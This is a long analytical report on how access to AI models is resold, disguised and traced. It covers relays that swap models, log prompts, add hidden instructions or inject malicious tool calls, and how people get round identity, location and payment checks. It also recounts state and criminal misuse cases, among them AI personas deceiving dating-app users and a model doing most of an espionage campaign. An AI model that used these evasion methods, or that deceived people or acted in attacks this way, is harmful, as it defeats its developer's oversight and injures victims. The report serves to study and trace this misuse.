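| Supplying a cheaper model under a false name | Good for some sellers, from tests by Zhang and colleagues |
| Selling buyers' prompts and answers | Alleged, with no confirmed sale |

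Lenhard worked on an AI gateway where people opened accounts in bulk for the free credits and later exploited the company's support chatbot. His experience shows that these supply methods exist, but not how much of the access they provide ends up in relays.

### Paying for one model and getting another

A relay chooses where to send each request, and the buyer sees only the answer and a label naming the model. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, tested whether the labels were true at three of the 17 services they studied. They checked eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek at each service, 24 tests in all, by sending a set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models.

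In 11 of the 24, the answers looked more like those of a different model. At two of the three services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, and one of them was charging OpenAI's full price for it. When the researchers tested the method on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three not, it was right 96% of the time.

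Four of the 11 failures do not look like cheating, however. In each, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A seller trying to save money has no obvious reason to make that substitution. The method may have confused closely related models, or the relay may have been badly run.

Qian cites this study as an audit of 17 relays that found widespread model swapping. Her example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the relays. But the researchers tested only three services, and the answers from all three still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suspect the relays used the right model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. The audit ran in late 2025 and didn't include Claude, the model at the centre of the Chinese trade.

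In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sell Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. They asked each relay 25 questions, five times each, that the real model usually gets right and cheaper models tend to miss, and they asked the official service the same questions. Results differed significantly from the official service for at least one model at seven of the ten cheap relays, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At the worst relay, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for Opus 5 through Anthropic. The gap at that relay was nearly the same in a second test 11 to 18 days later.

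The difference between cheap and expensive relays may be due to chance. A gap this large would turn up about 7% of the time if price made no difference, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy at their three services. Changed settings or instructions could also lower the scores without any swap.

The test can also miss real swaps. In simulations where a quarter of Astra's answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, it detected the swap only 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues chose relays with an English interface that accept cards or PayPal, so their results may not hold for relays that serve Chinese buyers.

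Swapping models can keep a request out of the developer's records. If the relay in Singapore had sent the hospital request to a free model on its own server, buyer 305's software would still label the answer "Claude", but Anthropic would have no record of the request. Police who seized the computer in Toronto and asked Anthropic for the matching request might then wrongly conclude that the file was a fake.

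### What a relay can do with the text

Every prompt and answer passes through the relay as plain text. Coding work is especially valuable because it includes real programs, the model's reasoning and signs of which answers worked. A company could use logs of this traffic for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and earn their real profit from the logs. She writes that whether operators systematically sell the logs "remains unverified", but later in the same article she says that the data "demonstrably" enters other markets. Her concrete evidence is that a public site for sharing AI models and data hosts several collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin. These could have come from relays or from somebody's own account. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum poster who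 describes distillation as a business worth billions of yuan but names no company.

Qian also argues that relays need this income to sell at 5–10% of list price. Poison Claude advertises similar prices and explains them with free credits alone, so low prices aren't proof that a relay is selling logs. Buyers can't find out by testing the service either, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a relay can store every conversation and still return perfect answers.

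If the sales do happen, they would make distillation much harder to attribute. Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three laboratories by looking at how the accounts behaved. A laboratory that bought a relay's logs wouldn't need any accounts, and Anthropic's records would contain only the everyday work of programmers who didn't know anyone was collecting it.

A relay can also change the text of the requests it forwards. For identical requests, five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The researchers could confirm that one of them charged for the extra tokens. The relay may have padded the count or added hidden instructions to each request. If it added instructions, the developer's log of the user's prompt would include words the user never wrote.

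Changes to the answers can do more damage, because coding agents act on what they receive. A model's answer may include a tool call, an instruction for the buyer's software to do something such as run a command or install a program. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, in which Liu and colleagues found nine that inserted malicious tool calls and 18 that misused credentials passing through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless requests, but four of the relays they tested returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them.

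Suppose the programmer in Chengdu asks for a bug fix, and the relay adds a command to Claude's answer that makes his computer attack someone else's. His computer would record the command as part of the answer, but Anthropic's log would not include it. An investigator who compared the two records could tell that the command came from somewhere in between.

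## How do false identities and shell companies get past sign-up checks?

Relay operators, who need a steady supply of accounts, and buyers who want their own must pass the same sign-up checks. Developers can look at where a new customer connects from and ask for a phone number, a payment card, an identity document with a face scan, or company papers. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that each check Anthropic added created a trade in ways around it. Some traders sell fakes, while others sell something real that belongs to another person, such as a phone number or a face, and a developer that examines it closely will find nothing wrong.

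### Where the customer seems to be

An IP address shows which network delivered a request to the developer, and it usually gives the right country if the customer connects directly. A VPN routes the traffic through a server elsewhere, so the developer sees that server's address instead. Most of these servers are in data centres, whose addresses are easy to look up, so a developer can often tell that a customer is using a VPN. It can't tell why, and many people use one for work or privacy.

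Qian writes that she could still use Claude in mainland China, through a VPN server in Singapore, without triggering an identity check. She also notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. A rich city with many regional head offices would use a lot of Claude anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many of the apparent Singapore users were really in China.

A residential proxy is harder to spot because the developer sees the IP address of an ordinary home. The residents may have agreed to share their connection by installing an app, or they may know nothing about it. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts behind residential proxies, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic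 quickly moved to a second pool.

If the request about the hospital's server had come through such a proxy, police who traced the address through the internet provider would have ended up at the home of a family whose router had relayed it.

An IP address can still link accounts. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. The account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. The shared addresses were good evidence that the relay and the farm shared an operator or a supplier, though they were poor evidence of where the operator was.

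Developers can also compare the address with other metadata. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic looks at the time zone on a user's computer. A VPN doesn't change that setting. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that users in China often complain that Anthropic suspended them without warning although they had a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method. These social media complaints can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a foreign address alone doesn't protect an account for long.

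### Phone numbers and payment cards

When a developer texts a code to a phone, entering that code proves that whoever is signing up could read messages sent to that number at that moment. Account merchants buy foreign numbers that pass this check. These numbers may have registered owners, but those owners aren't the customers.

Many AI services don't ask for a phone number. Intezer compared seven companies that let people use models for free, and only the French developer Mistral required a verified phone number. The others required at most an email address, and a disposable one was enough.

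A payment card is better evidence of identity, because a bank or card company has usually checked who holds it. The developer learns that the issuer approved the charge and, in some countries, that the billing address matches the issuer's records. A stolen card passes this test until its owner notices. A virtual card, a number issued without a physical card, also passes, and some issuers know little about who is using the number. A broker can also pay for someone else's account with his own card.

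The intermediaries that fund accounts in exchange for cryptocurrency leave the developer with "no usable identity to pursue", according to Intezer. The developer may ban an account once it detects abuse, but a replacement is cheap. In Intezer's comparison of five ways attackers reach AI models, this method scored at or near the top for model quality.

Investigators may still be able to trace the buyer through the intermediary, which knows which digital wallet paid it. Transfers in most cryptocurrencies are public, so investigators can sometimes follow the money back to the exchange where the buyer bought the coins. Most large exchanges check their customers' identity, but brokers have for years sold exchange accounts in other people's names, so the account may not identify the buyer.

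### What Anthropic's identity check proves

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove their identity. It told reporters that this applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to pass the check when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. In September, Anthropic added that signs of resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, can also lead to a check. It bans accounts that fail.

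Most people can open an account without showing a document. Many of those who have to show one will already have an account that looked suspicious for another reason.

The user needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An earlier version of its page allowed a webcam for the selfie, but the current one requires a phone, perhaps to make faked video harder to use. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for example when it reviews an appeal, and will share them if the law requires it.

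A successful check proves that a living person with a particular face had a particular document that day, but not who will use the account later. If Anthropic had checked the student in Manila whose account the relay in Singapore was using, the student could have passed with a genuine card. Anthropic would then have had a verified record of someone who had sent none of the requests.

Criminals can also try to fake the ID document and the face. Qian writes that AI-made IDs have passed checks on major platforms and that deepfake tools can pass a remote face scan, but she gives no example involving Claude.

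Criminals can pass an identity check without forgery by tricking a real person into completing it. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking criminal group sending people to a copy of a verification page, which passed everything they entered to the real one. Once a person completed the check, the group took over the verified session. The group was also mass-producing accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. Anthropic doesn't say that the group used this method to get AI accounts, but it would work on any service that checks identity remotely, and the person whose face is on file wouldn't know.

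### Paid a dollar to be a customer

The simplest way to pass a face check is to pay a real person to take it. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation by Cheng into Indonesians who open and verify Claude accounts for strangers in China. Anthropic serves Indonesia, so an Indonesian sign-up isn't suspicious in itself.

One of them, a 24-year-old whom Cheng calls Victoria, saw an offer on X in early November. The person who posted it added her to a group chat, where brokers gave her an email address and a payment card. She used them to open an account and buy a subscription, and earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1. She never learned who would use the account.

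Azwa, a university student, did a similar job and then began recruiting. Each account paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), with 30,000 going to the person who opened it and 20,000 to Azwa. She thinks she brought in about 20 people. A face check appeared on some devices, and the job ended if it failed.

When the check succeeds, the name, document and face all belong to one real person, but someone else uses the account, and the email address and card came from brokers. If the developer became suspicious and asked for more proof of identity, it would only get more proof of the first person's identity.

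The interviews are the best evidence for this trade, but Cheng quotes only two of the people who opened accounts. The story that spread online came from recruiters, who posted about a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle trip from Bali to collect accounts in villages. Cheng matched one of their shots to a river bend in East Java and another to a restaurant in Sumatra, which shows that they made at least some of the journey but not that villagers opened accounts. HK01's news report *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊*, from Hong Kong, makes the same point about the photos.

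Cheng cites a count by Siberaman, an Indonesian publication, of 28 online listings in which 16 sellers advertised help with Claude's verification. According to HK01, Siberaman saved screenshots of advertisements but could not confirm that any of these services had completed a sale. The number of accounts opened this way is unknown.

Most of the money goes to the middlemen. One shop, which a recruiter linked to from his profile, charged $20 to arrange a verification, while Azwa's recruits earned about $1.63 for a whole job. The shop also charged $180 a month for Claude Max, Anthropic's more expensive subscription. The recruiter's colleague described this as a rental of an account that both the customer and the person who registered it could use. Someone examining the account later could therefore find requests from both people.

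Buyers don't always get or keep the accounts they pay for. Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Max account but never got in, because somebody had already changed the password. One seller warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the check, and offered no refund. Anthropic's earlier page listed sign-up from an unsupported location as one reason for such bans, so passing the check with a genuine face doesn't protect an account that was opened from one.

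Sellers therefore have reason to make an account's apparent location match the identity used to open it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar market for accounts on Outlier, a platform that pays people to help train AI. A reporter posing as a buyer was offered a European account and a proxy for $70.

The same thing may be happening in Russia. *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* reports that middlemen charge 4,000–5,000 roubles to have workers from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan verify accounts for Russian users. The article appeared in Life.ru, a tabloid, which took the story from a Telegram channel. It also mentions complaints from Russian citizens living abroad who lost paid accounts after a passport check. If these reports are true, Anthropic blocked some people who used their own names and accepted accounts verified by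 hired strangers.

### An older trade in borrowed names

Cheng found that many of the brokers had already been paying people to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, so they didn't have to build a workforce for Claude. In 2021, a security researcher described a group that paid freelancers $5–10 for each successful check. By 2024, recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering 25,000–30,000 rupiah, less than $2, to verify an account on the exchange Bybit. One broker who now supplies Claude accounts in batches to relay operators told Cheng that mostly "the same people overseas" did the work.

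Cheng also calculates a fall of about 98% from the 600 yuan (about $90) that a buyer in Beijing paid for someone's identity documents in 2019 to the higher 2024 offer. But the 2024 figure is a worker's pay and the 2019 figure is a customer's price, so the difference mostly measures the middleman's share. The cheapest Claude verification on one price-tracking site in November 2026 was 65 yuan, which suggests a smaller fall, though that compares two different services.

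Banks have dealt with people who lend their names for longer than AI developers have. Someone who holds an account or a company on another person's behalf is called a nominee, and a passport check can't expose one because the passport is genuine. Since 2018, a US Treasury rule has made banks ask most new company customers to name anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, as well as one person who controls it. Banks can generally rely on the customer's answer unless they have reason to doubt it, so they also watch what the account does. An account that receives wages for people its holder has never met, and is emptied the same day, is suspicious even if its paperwork is in order. Banks can also follow stolen money to the next account, which may belong to the person who gave the orders. AI developers can watch how accounts are used too, but a model's answer can be copied to anyone without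 creating another entry in the developer's records.

A dollar doesn't compensate people for the risks of lending their names. Qian points out that brokers can resell a face photo collected for a Claude sign-up check to someone who wants to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the person pictured may face the legal consequences.

### Company papers

According to its current page, Anthropic also asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, along with a photo ID from whoever completes the check. This can establish that a company with that name exists and that an identifiable person claims to act for it. The list doesn't include the company's owners, although whether Anthropic's ban on firms that Chinese companies control applies depends on who they are. Anthropic may ask for more when it negotiates a large contract.

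A shell company is a registered business, so it would pass a check of business registration. The ID submitted with it could belong to a hired stranger.

The best-known claim is that resellers registered shell companies in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia and used them to sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or AWS. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, took it from The Chosun in South Korea, which drew at least partly on The Information. The article names no company or contract and gives no number of cases. No court filing or official case appears to confirm the claim. Resellers would have a motive, since registering a company is cheap and a business contract can provide far more access than a personal subscription, which makes the claim plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

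Anthropic's September report describes a related case. It alleges that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax built a relay service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. That evidence is weak, because relay customers mostly want Claude and GPT. Anthropic also doesn't name the shell company, explain how it discovered the connection, or say whether the company signed a contract with Anthropic. The case involves a shell company selling to users, whereas the press claim is about shell companies buying from developers.

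The same report mentions a "fleet of throwaway organizations" behind a network of deceptive dating apps. These were probably customer accounts rather than registered companies, since Anthropic calls a customer's account on its platform an "organization".

There is better evidence for the use of real companies. The Financial Times found that the Chinese fintech company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to Free Press Journal. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they used through VPNs. These arrangements reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

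A subsidiary like Ant's has genuine papers and a known parent, so a developer that checks ownership can find the connection. Before the 2025 ownership rule, the connection might not have mattered, because Anthropic had told Reuters that some overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use Claude. A shell company, by contrast, is useful because searching the company register doesn't reveal who is behind it.

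When a cloud platform sells access to a model, the platform's checks have to work too. AWS told Reuters that Bedrock customers must accept Anthropic's licence, which prohibits access from China. Accepting a licence doesn't prove where a customer's users are, and AWS is better placed than Anthropic to find out because it holds the customer record.

One of Anthropic's biological misuse cases suggests how a business arrangement can hide who is using a model. In May 2026, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator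 returned within days. Within weeks, he was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

Anthropic doesn't say who those partners were, whether they knew about the scientists, or whether any of them was a shell company. Since developers grant zero retention only to approved customers, at least one business in the chain had presumably passed a review. For requests that came through that partner, Anthropic would have had the partner's name and the results of Anthropic's safety filters, but not the scientists' names or the text of their requests.

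## Which state actors and criminals have been found using such accounts?

Most public evidence about who uses stolen, resold or disguised accounts comes from the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports every few months about people they have caught misusing AI models, and Microsoft went to court over Storm-2139, the group with the stolen Azure keys. The reports describe what these people did with a model in much more detail than how they got access to it.

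Anthropic's newest report, from September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes 37 cases, not counting the campaigns in which Chinese AI companies trained their own models on Claude's output. In 11 of the 37, it gives some information about how the user reached Claude. Three users ran at least part of their work on stolen keys, three used relays or resellers, and five hid their location behind a VPN or a rented server. In the other 26, Anthropic doesn't say how the user reached Claude, though it gives related details for some. For example, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts in rotation to write fake news, but Anthropic doesn't say where the accounts came from.

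It doesn't say whose name was on the account, even in the 11. It mentions no stranger hired to pass an identity check and no shell company signing up as a customer. Spies and criminals may still use these routes often, since a borrowed account verified with a genuine passport is hard to recognise. There were also few controls to get round in the first few months, before the identity checks began.

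### Ten cases

The table covers nine cases from that report and one from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). It favours cases with a stated route, so it can't show how common each route is. Codes that begin with GTG are Anthropic's labels, and Google uses UNC for a cluster of activity it hasn't matched to an established group.

| Actor | Purpose | Route to the model, as reported | What tied the account to the actor | Stated confidence |
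|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking spies | Breaking into Ukrainian and European governments and drone makers | Not stated | An alias, methods and targets | "Consistent with" public reporting on a Russian group |
| GTG-34001, three Iranian propaganda bodies | Planning influence campaigns | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | Their own remarks, branded documents, public sources | No level given |
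| GTG-17002, defence researcher in China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Not stated | Account metadata and flagged text | No level given |
| UNC5673, hacking group linked to China | Not stated for the models; the group targets governments in Asia | Software that pools accounts; source of the accounts not stated | Not stated | No level given |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Stealing and publishing political data | Keys found in published software | Not stated | No level given |
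| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Data theft and extortion | Keys stolen from victims, for part of the work | Shared methods and aims | "Suspected" |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Data theft, then attacks on AI companies | Keys stolen from an AI vendor, for part of the work | Not stated | No level given |
| GTG-15001, app studio in China | Dating apps with AI personas posing as people | Chinese resellers and relays | Not fully stated; staff held some accounts directly | No level given |
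| GTG-27005, freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Rented servers | Not stated; Anthropic assessed ties to a university | No level given |
| Bird flu researcher outside the US | Planning and writing up experiments | Rented US server and a private email service | Name and institution withheld | No level given |

Anthropic gives a confidence level (high, medium or low) for its conclusions about the actor in only five of the 37 cases, none of them in the table. All five involve governments, state media or contractors. Anthropic links one account to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. It has only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security, rather than the security service itself, carried out an operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. It doesn't say how the users got access in any of the five cases.

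### Criminals on a victim's key

Several criminal groups now break into companies mainly to get at their AI accounts. Anthropic points out that thieves can sell a stolen key or use it for their own work without paying, and that it also gives them cover because "the activity is attributed to the credential's legitimate owner."

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took AI keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. One of them, apparently using the same key, continued building a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French police.

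The affiliates already had other access to Claude when they stole a key, and then moved their work to the victim's key. GTG-50020, the group that tricked people into completing identity checks on a copied page, did the same. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several developers' models. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt to reach that model failed.

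A switch like this could help an investigator link the accounts, because the same job stops on one and resumes on another. Anthropic doesn't say whether it linked them this way, or whose names were on the earlier accounts.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause, worked for a month using only other people's keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them, and broke into at least 14. The stolen material included donor and member records. The hacktivist combined some of it with older leaks in a search site where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

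The keys came from containers, packaged copies of software that programmers publish for others to run. A program checked which keys worked and spread the requests among them, so that the hacktivist's traffic blended in with each owner's. The setup resembles a relay's account pool with a single customer, except that the account owners don't know they are in it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked several owners' keys to one person. It published a list of network addresses that the hacktivist used, and these probably helped, because a program that rotates keys on one machine tends to use the same addresses for all of them. Anthropic describes the hacktivist as a single French speaker but gives no name or country.

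Other criminals steal from people looking for cheap access. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised discounted access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other relays, so other people's requests could then run on those customers' accounts. Anthropic describes the group as a supplier and doesn't say how, or whether, it reached Claude, so it is among the 26 cases with no stated route.

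Criminals also buy access through relays as ordinary customers. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude operated most of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 fake profiles exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 real users. Resellers supplied and rotated the studio's access. Each conversation looked as if it came from an ordinary role-play app, and the text did not show that users were being deceived and charged for messages.

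Google describes a different arrangement, in which the requests come from the victim's own device. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen to get the next place to tap. The program contains an API key, which its operator can replace remotely. Google's log would presumably show the infected phone's address and the account the key belongs to, but Google doesn't say whose account that was. It disabled the assets behind the program but named no operator.

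### State groups

Anthropic's best-known state case is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and the model did most of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report mentions the campaign only in passing and doesn't discuss how the group got its accounts. It says that every class of attacker Anthropic has investigated since has adopted the same way of working.

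That makes attribution harder. Investigators used to treat a large, skilful operation as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide, since one hacktivist with stolen keys ran a campaign that until recently would have needed a team. Investigators therefore have to rely more on other evidence, including account records that may be false.

A false name on the account would not weaken Anthropic's attribution of the Russian-speaking spies in the table. The spies used Claude at every stage of their operations, and Anthropic does not say how they signed up. It bases the attribution on an alias, the group's methods and its choice of targets, which it calls "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had published its own findings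 in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi. But "consistent with" is a cautious phrase, and another group could copy methods that are already public.

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian operators used VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official branding in the footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and, for one of the three operations, against account data too. Users who disguise themselves at sign-up may forget that the developer can also read their conversations. People who use a model for office work will eventually give it identifying details such as letterheads, job titles and their boss's name.

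What users write about themselves can also be false. One user in China, who was working on a system to intercept torpedoes, claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the user was probably linked to a Chinese manufacturer, but couldn't identify which one. Such claims are weak evidence of identity. A footer on the fortieth draft of a ministry's plan is stronger evidence, because nobody wrote it for the developer to read.

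UNC5673 is the clearest public example of a state-linked group using relay software. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that UNC5673 uses one publicly available program to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and a second for similar pooling. The report draws on Gemini, the intelligence group's own research and casework by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Its claim about UNC5673 appears to be the finding that SOCRadar credits to Mandiant. Google doesn't explain in the report how it saw the software in use, where the accounts came from or what UNC5673 asked the models to do.

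UNC5673 may run this software itself instead of buying access from a seller. If so, no outside relay operator would have a log that could be used to tell the group's members apart.

Google reports weaker evidence about a second group linked to China, UNC6201. Google saw the group attempt to use a public script that opens premium AI accounts in bulk and immediately cancels them, but this doesn't show that the group obtained any accounts. Google also describes how APT27, another Chinese group, used Gemini to help build software for managing a network that hides the origin of attacks, but doesn't say how the group got into Gemini.

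OpenAI often attributes operations only to a country, and does so tentatively. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations that appeared to come from China and that OpenAI connected to apparent surveillance and anti-American content. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers a scam network apparently in Cambodia and a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption. Any users who were in China or Russia had presumably got around OpenAI's block on access from those countries.

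Spies and criminals are not always easy to tell apart. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea. In 2026, it traced an espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They scouted foreign governments, but the break-ins they carried out by hand were all against victims in China. One of the group was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. They may have been working for the state, trying to impress a future employer, or both.

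### Chinese military researchers

Some Chinese military researchers have disclosed their use of American models in their own publications. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters on July 31 that they had trained Chinese models on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The evidence is more than 80 academic papers and patents, according to NDTV's copy of the story, *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. A fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, had analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases.

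In a 2025 paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Reuters writes that GPT-3.5 processed "sensitive military source code", but also that the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. These statements are easiest to reconcile if the researchers sent OpenAI ordinary code and kept the secret code for their own model, in which case OpenAI's log would contain nothing that looked military.

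Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts. This would probably have looked like routine commercial work.

The researchers are named in this case but their account is unknown, whereas in a takedown the developer starts with an account and has to work out who was using it. Naming a model in a paper doesn't show which account produced the text. The researchers could have used a relay, as many Chinese academics do, gone through a colleague abroad, or drawn on a collection of answers gathered by someone else. The unit in Beijing may not have needed to evade anything. GPT-3.5 was already an old model by 2025, so the researchers could have made their summaries before OpenAI began blocking Chinese traffic in July 2024.

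Anthropic has seen similar work by one of its own users, the defence researcher in the table. The researcher built 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on an opponent's radars and missile sites, and midway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account metadata and flagged text linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic doesn't identify the person.

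### People who only wanted access

Many users who hide their location are neither spies nor criminals, but some of them appear in these reports alongside people who are. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian freelancers who were building the drone swarm, and eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The swarm's software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval, but Anthropic concluded that the team wasn't a state body. It couldn't verify the team's claims of government funding.

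Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even a confirmed link between an account and a hostile government's institute is therefore weak evidence of what the account is used for.

The bird flu researcher falls somewhere in between. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how a dangerous strain adapts to mammals. Such work could help detect a pandemic early or help cause one. Because Anthropic's filters block the riskiest biology on its stronger models, the researcher used only weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave limited, mostly clerical help. It describes the people in all five of its biology cases as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm.

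In May 2026, Anthropic banned two other scientists, who were studying toxins, for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. A developer can close an account under a location rule without deciding what its owner intended, so a ban for evading the rule is poor evidence of any other wrongdoing.

### How the developers choose

The figure of 11 cases in 37 can't show how often attackers use false accounts, because Anthropic chose which cases to disclose. Anthropic says that its published cases aren't typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel. Anthropic (2025) similarly described the cases in its August 2025 report as sophisticated ones that its team had investigated deeply. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, while the cyber chapter of the September report has six case studies. One case can involve many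 accounts, and the periods covered by the bans and the report only partly overlap, but Anthropic clearly never publicly explains most of its bans.

A case can appear only if the developer notices it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools and enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, and works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows." For example, it found a network of fake political posts in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group.

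This process is more likely to identify careless users. The Iranian operators named their employers, and a Russian procurement agent in another case described himself as a manager at a Moscow design bureau. Someone who used a stolen key for a few unremarkable requests a day and never mentioned a name would be much less likely to be identified. The published cases therefore probably make attribution look easier than it is, and may understate how well the better access routes work.

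Developers also have reasons to withhold details. A precise description of a working route would help others use it. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries to protect them, and it shares some findings only with governments or other companies. Its published conclusions also suit its interests. It uses the biology cases to argue for keeping customers' data and checking who they are, and the key thefts to warn customers against unauthorised sellers. The facts may well be accurate, but outsiders can't see the cases that would have supported a different argument.

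No developer sees a whole operation either. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such activity is seldom limited to one platform, and some groups use several companies' models. Google found criminals' code for bypassing two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals, partly because the code included an invented severity score and the tidy explanatory comments typical of a model's output. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. If Google is right, the account records are at another company, or don't exist because the criminals ran a model themselves.

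## How far can activity be traced when the customer record is false?

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This accusation is the best public test of how far a developer can trace the people behind false customer records. Anthropic named all three companies with high confidence, without relying on the names given at sign-up.

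The alleged purpose was distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own weaker model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission, through false accounts, from a country it doesn't serve.

The DeepSeek accounts also sent Claude two less obvious kinds of request. One was to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. The other was to take a finished answer and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. That reasoning can teach the weaker model a method as well as a result.

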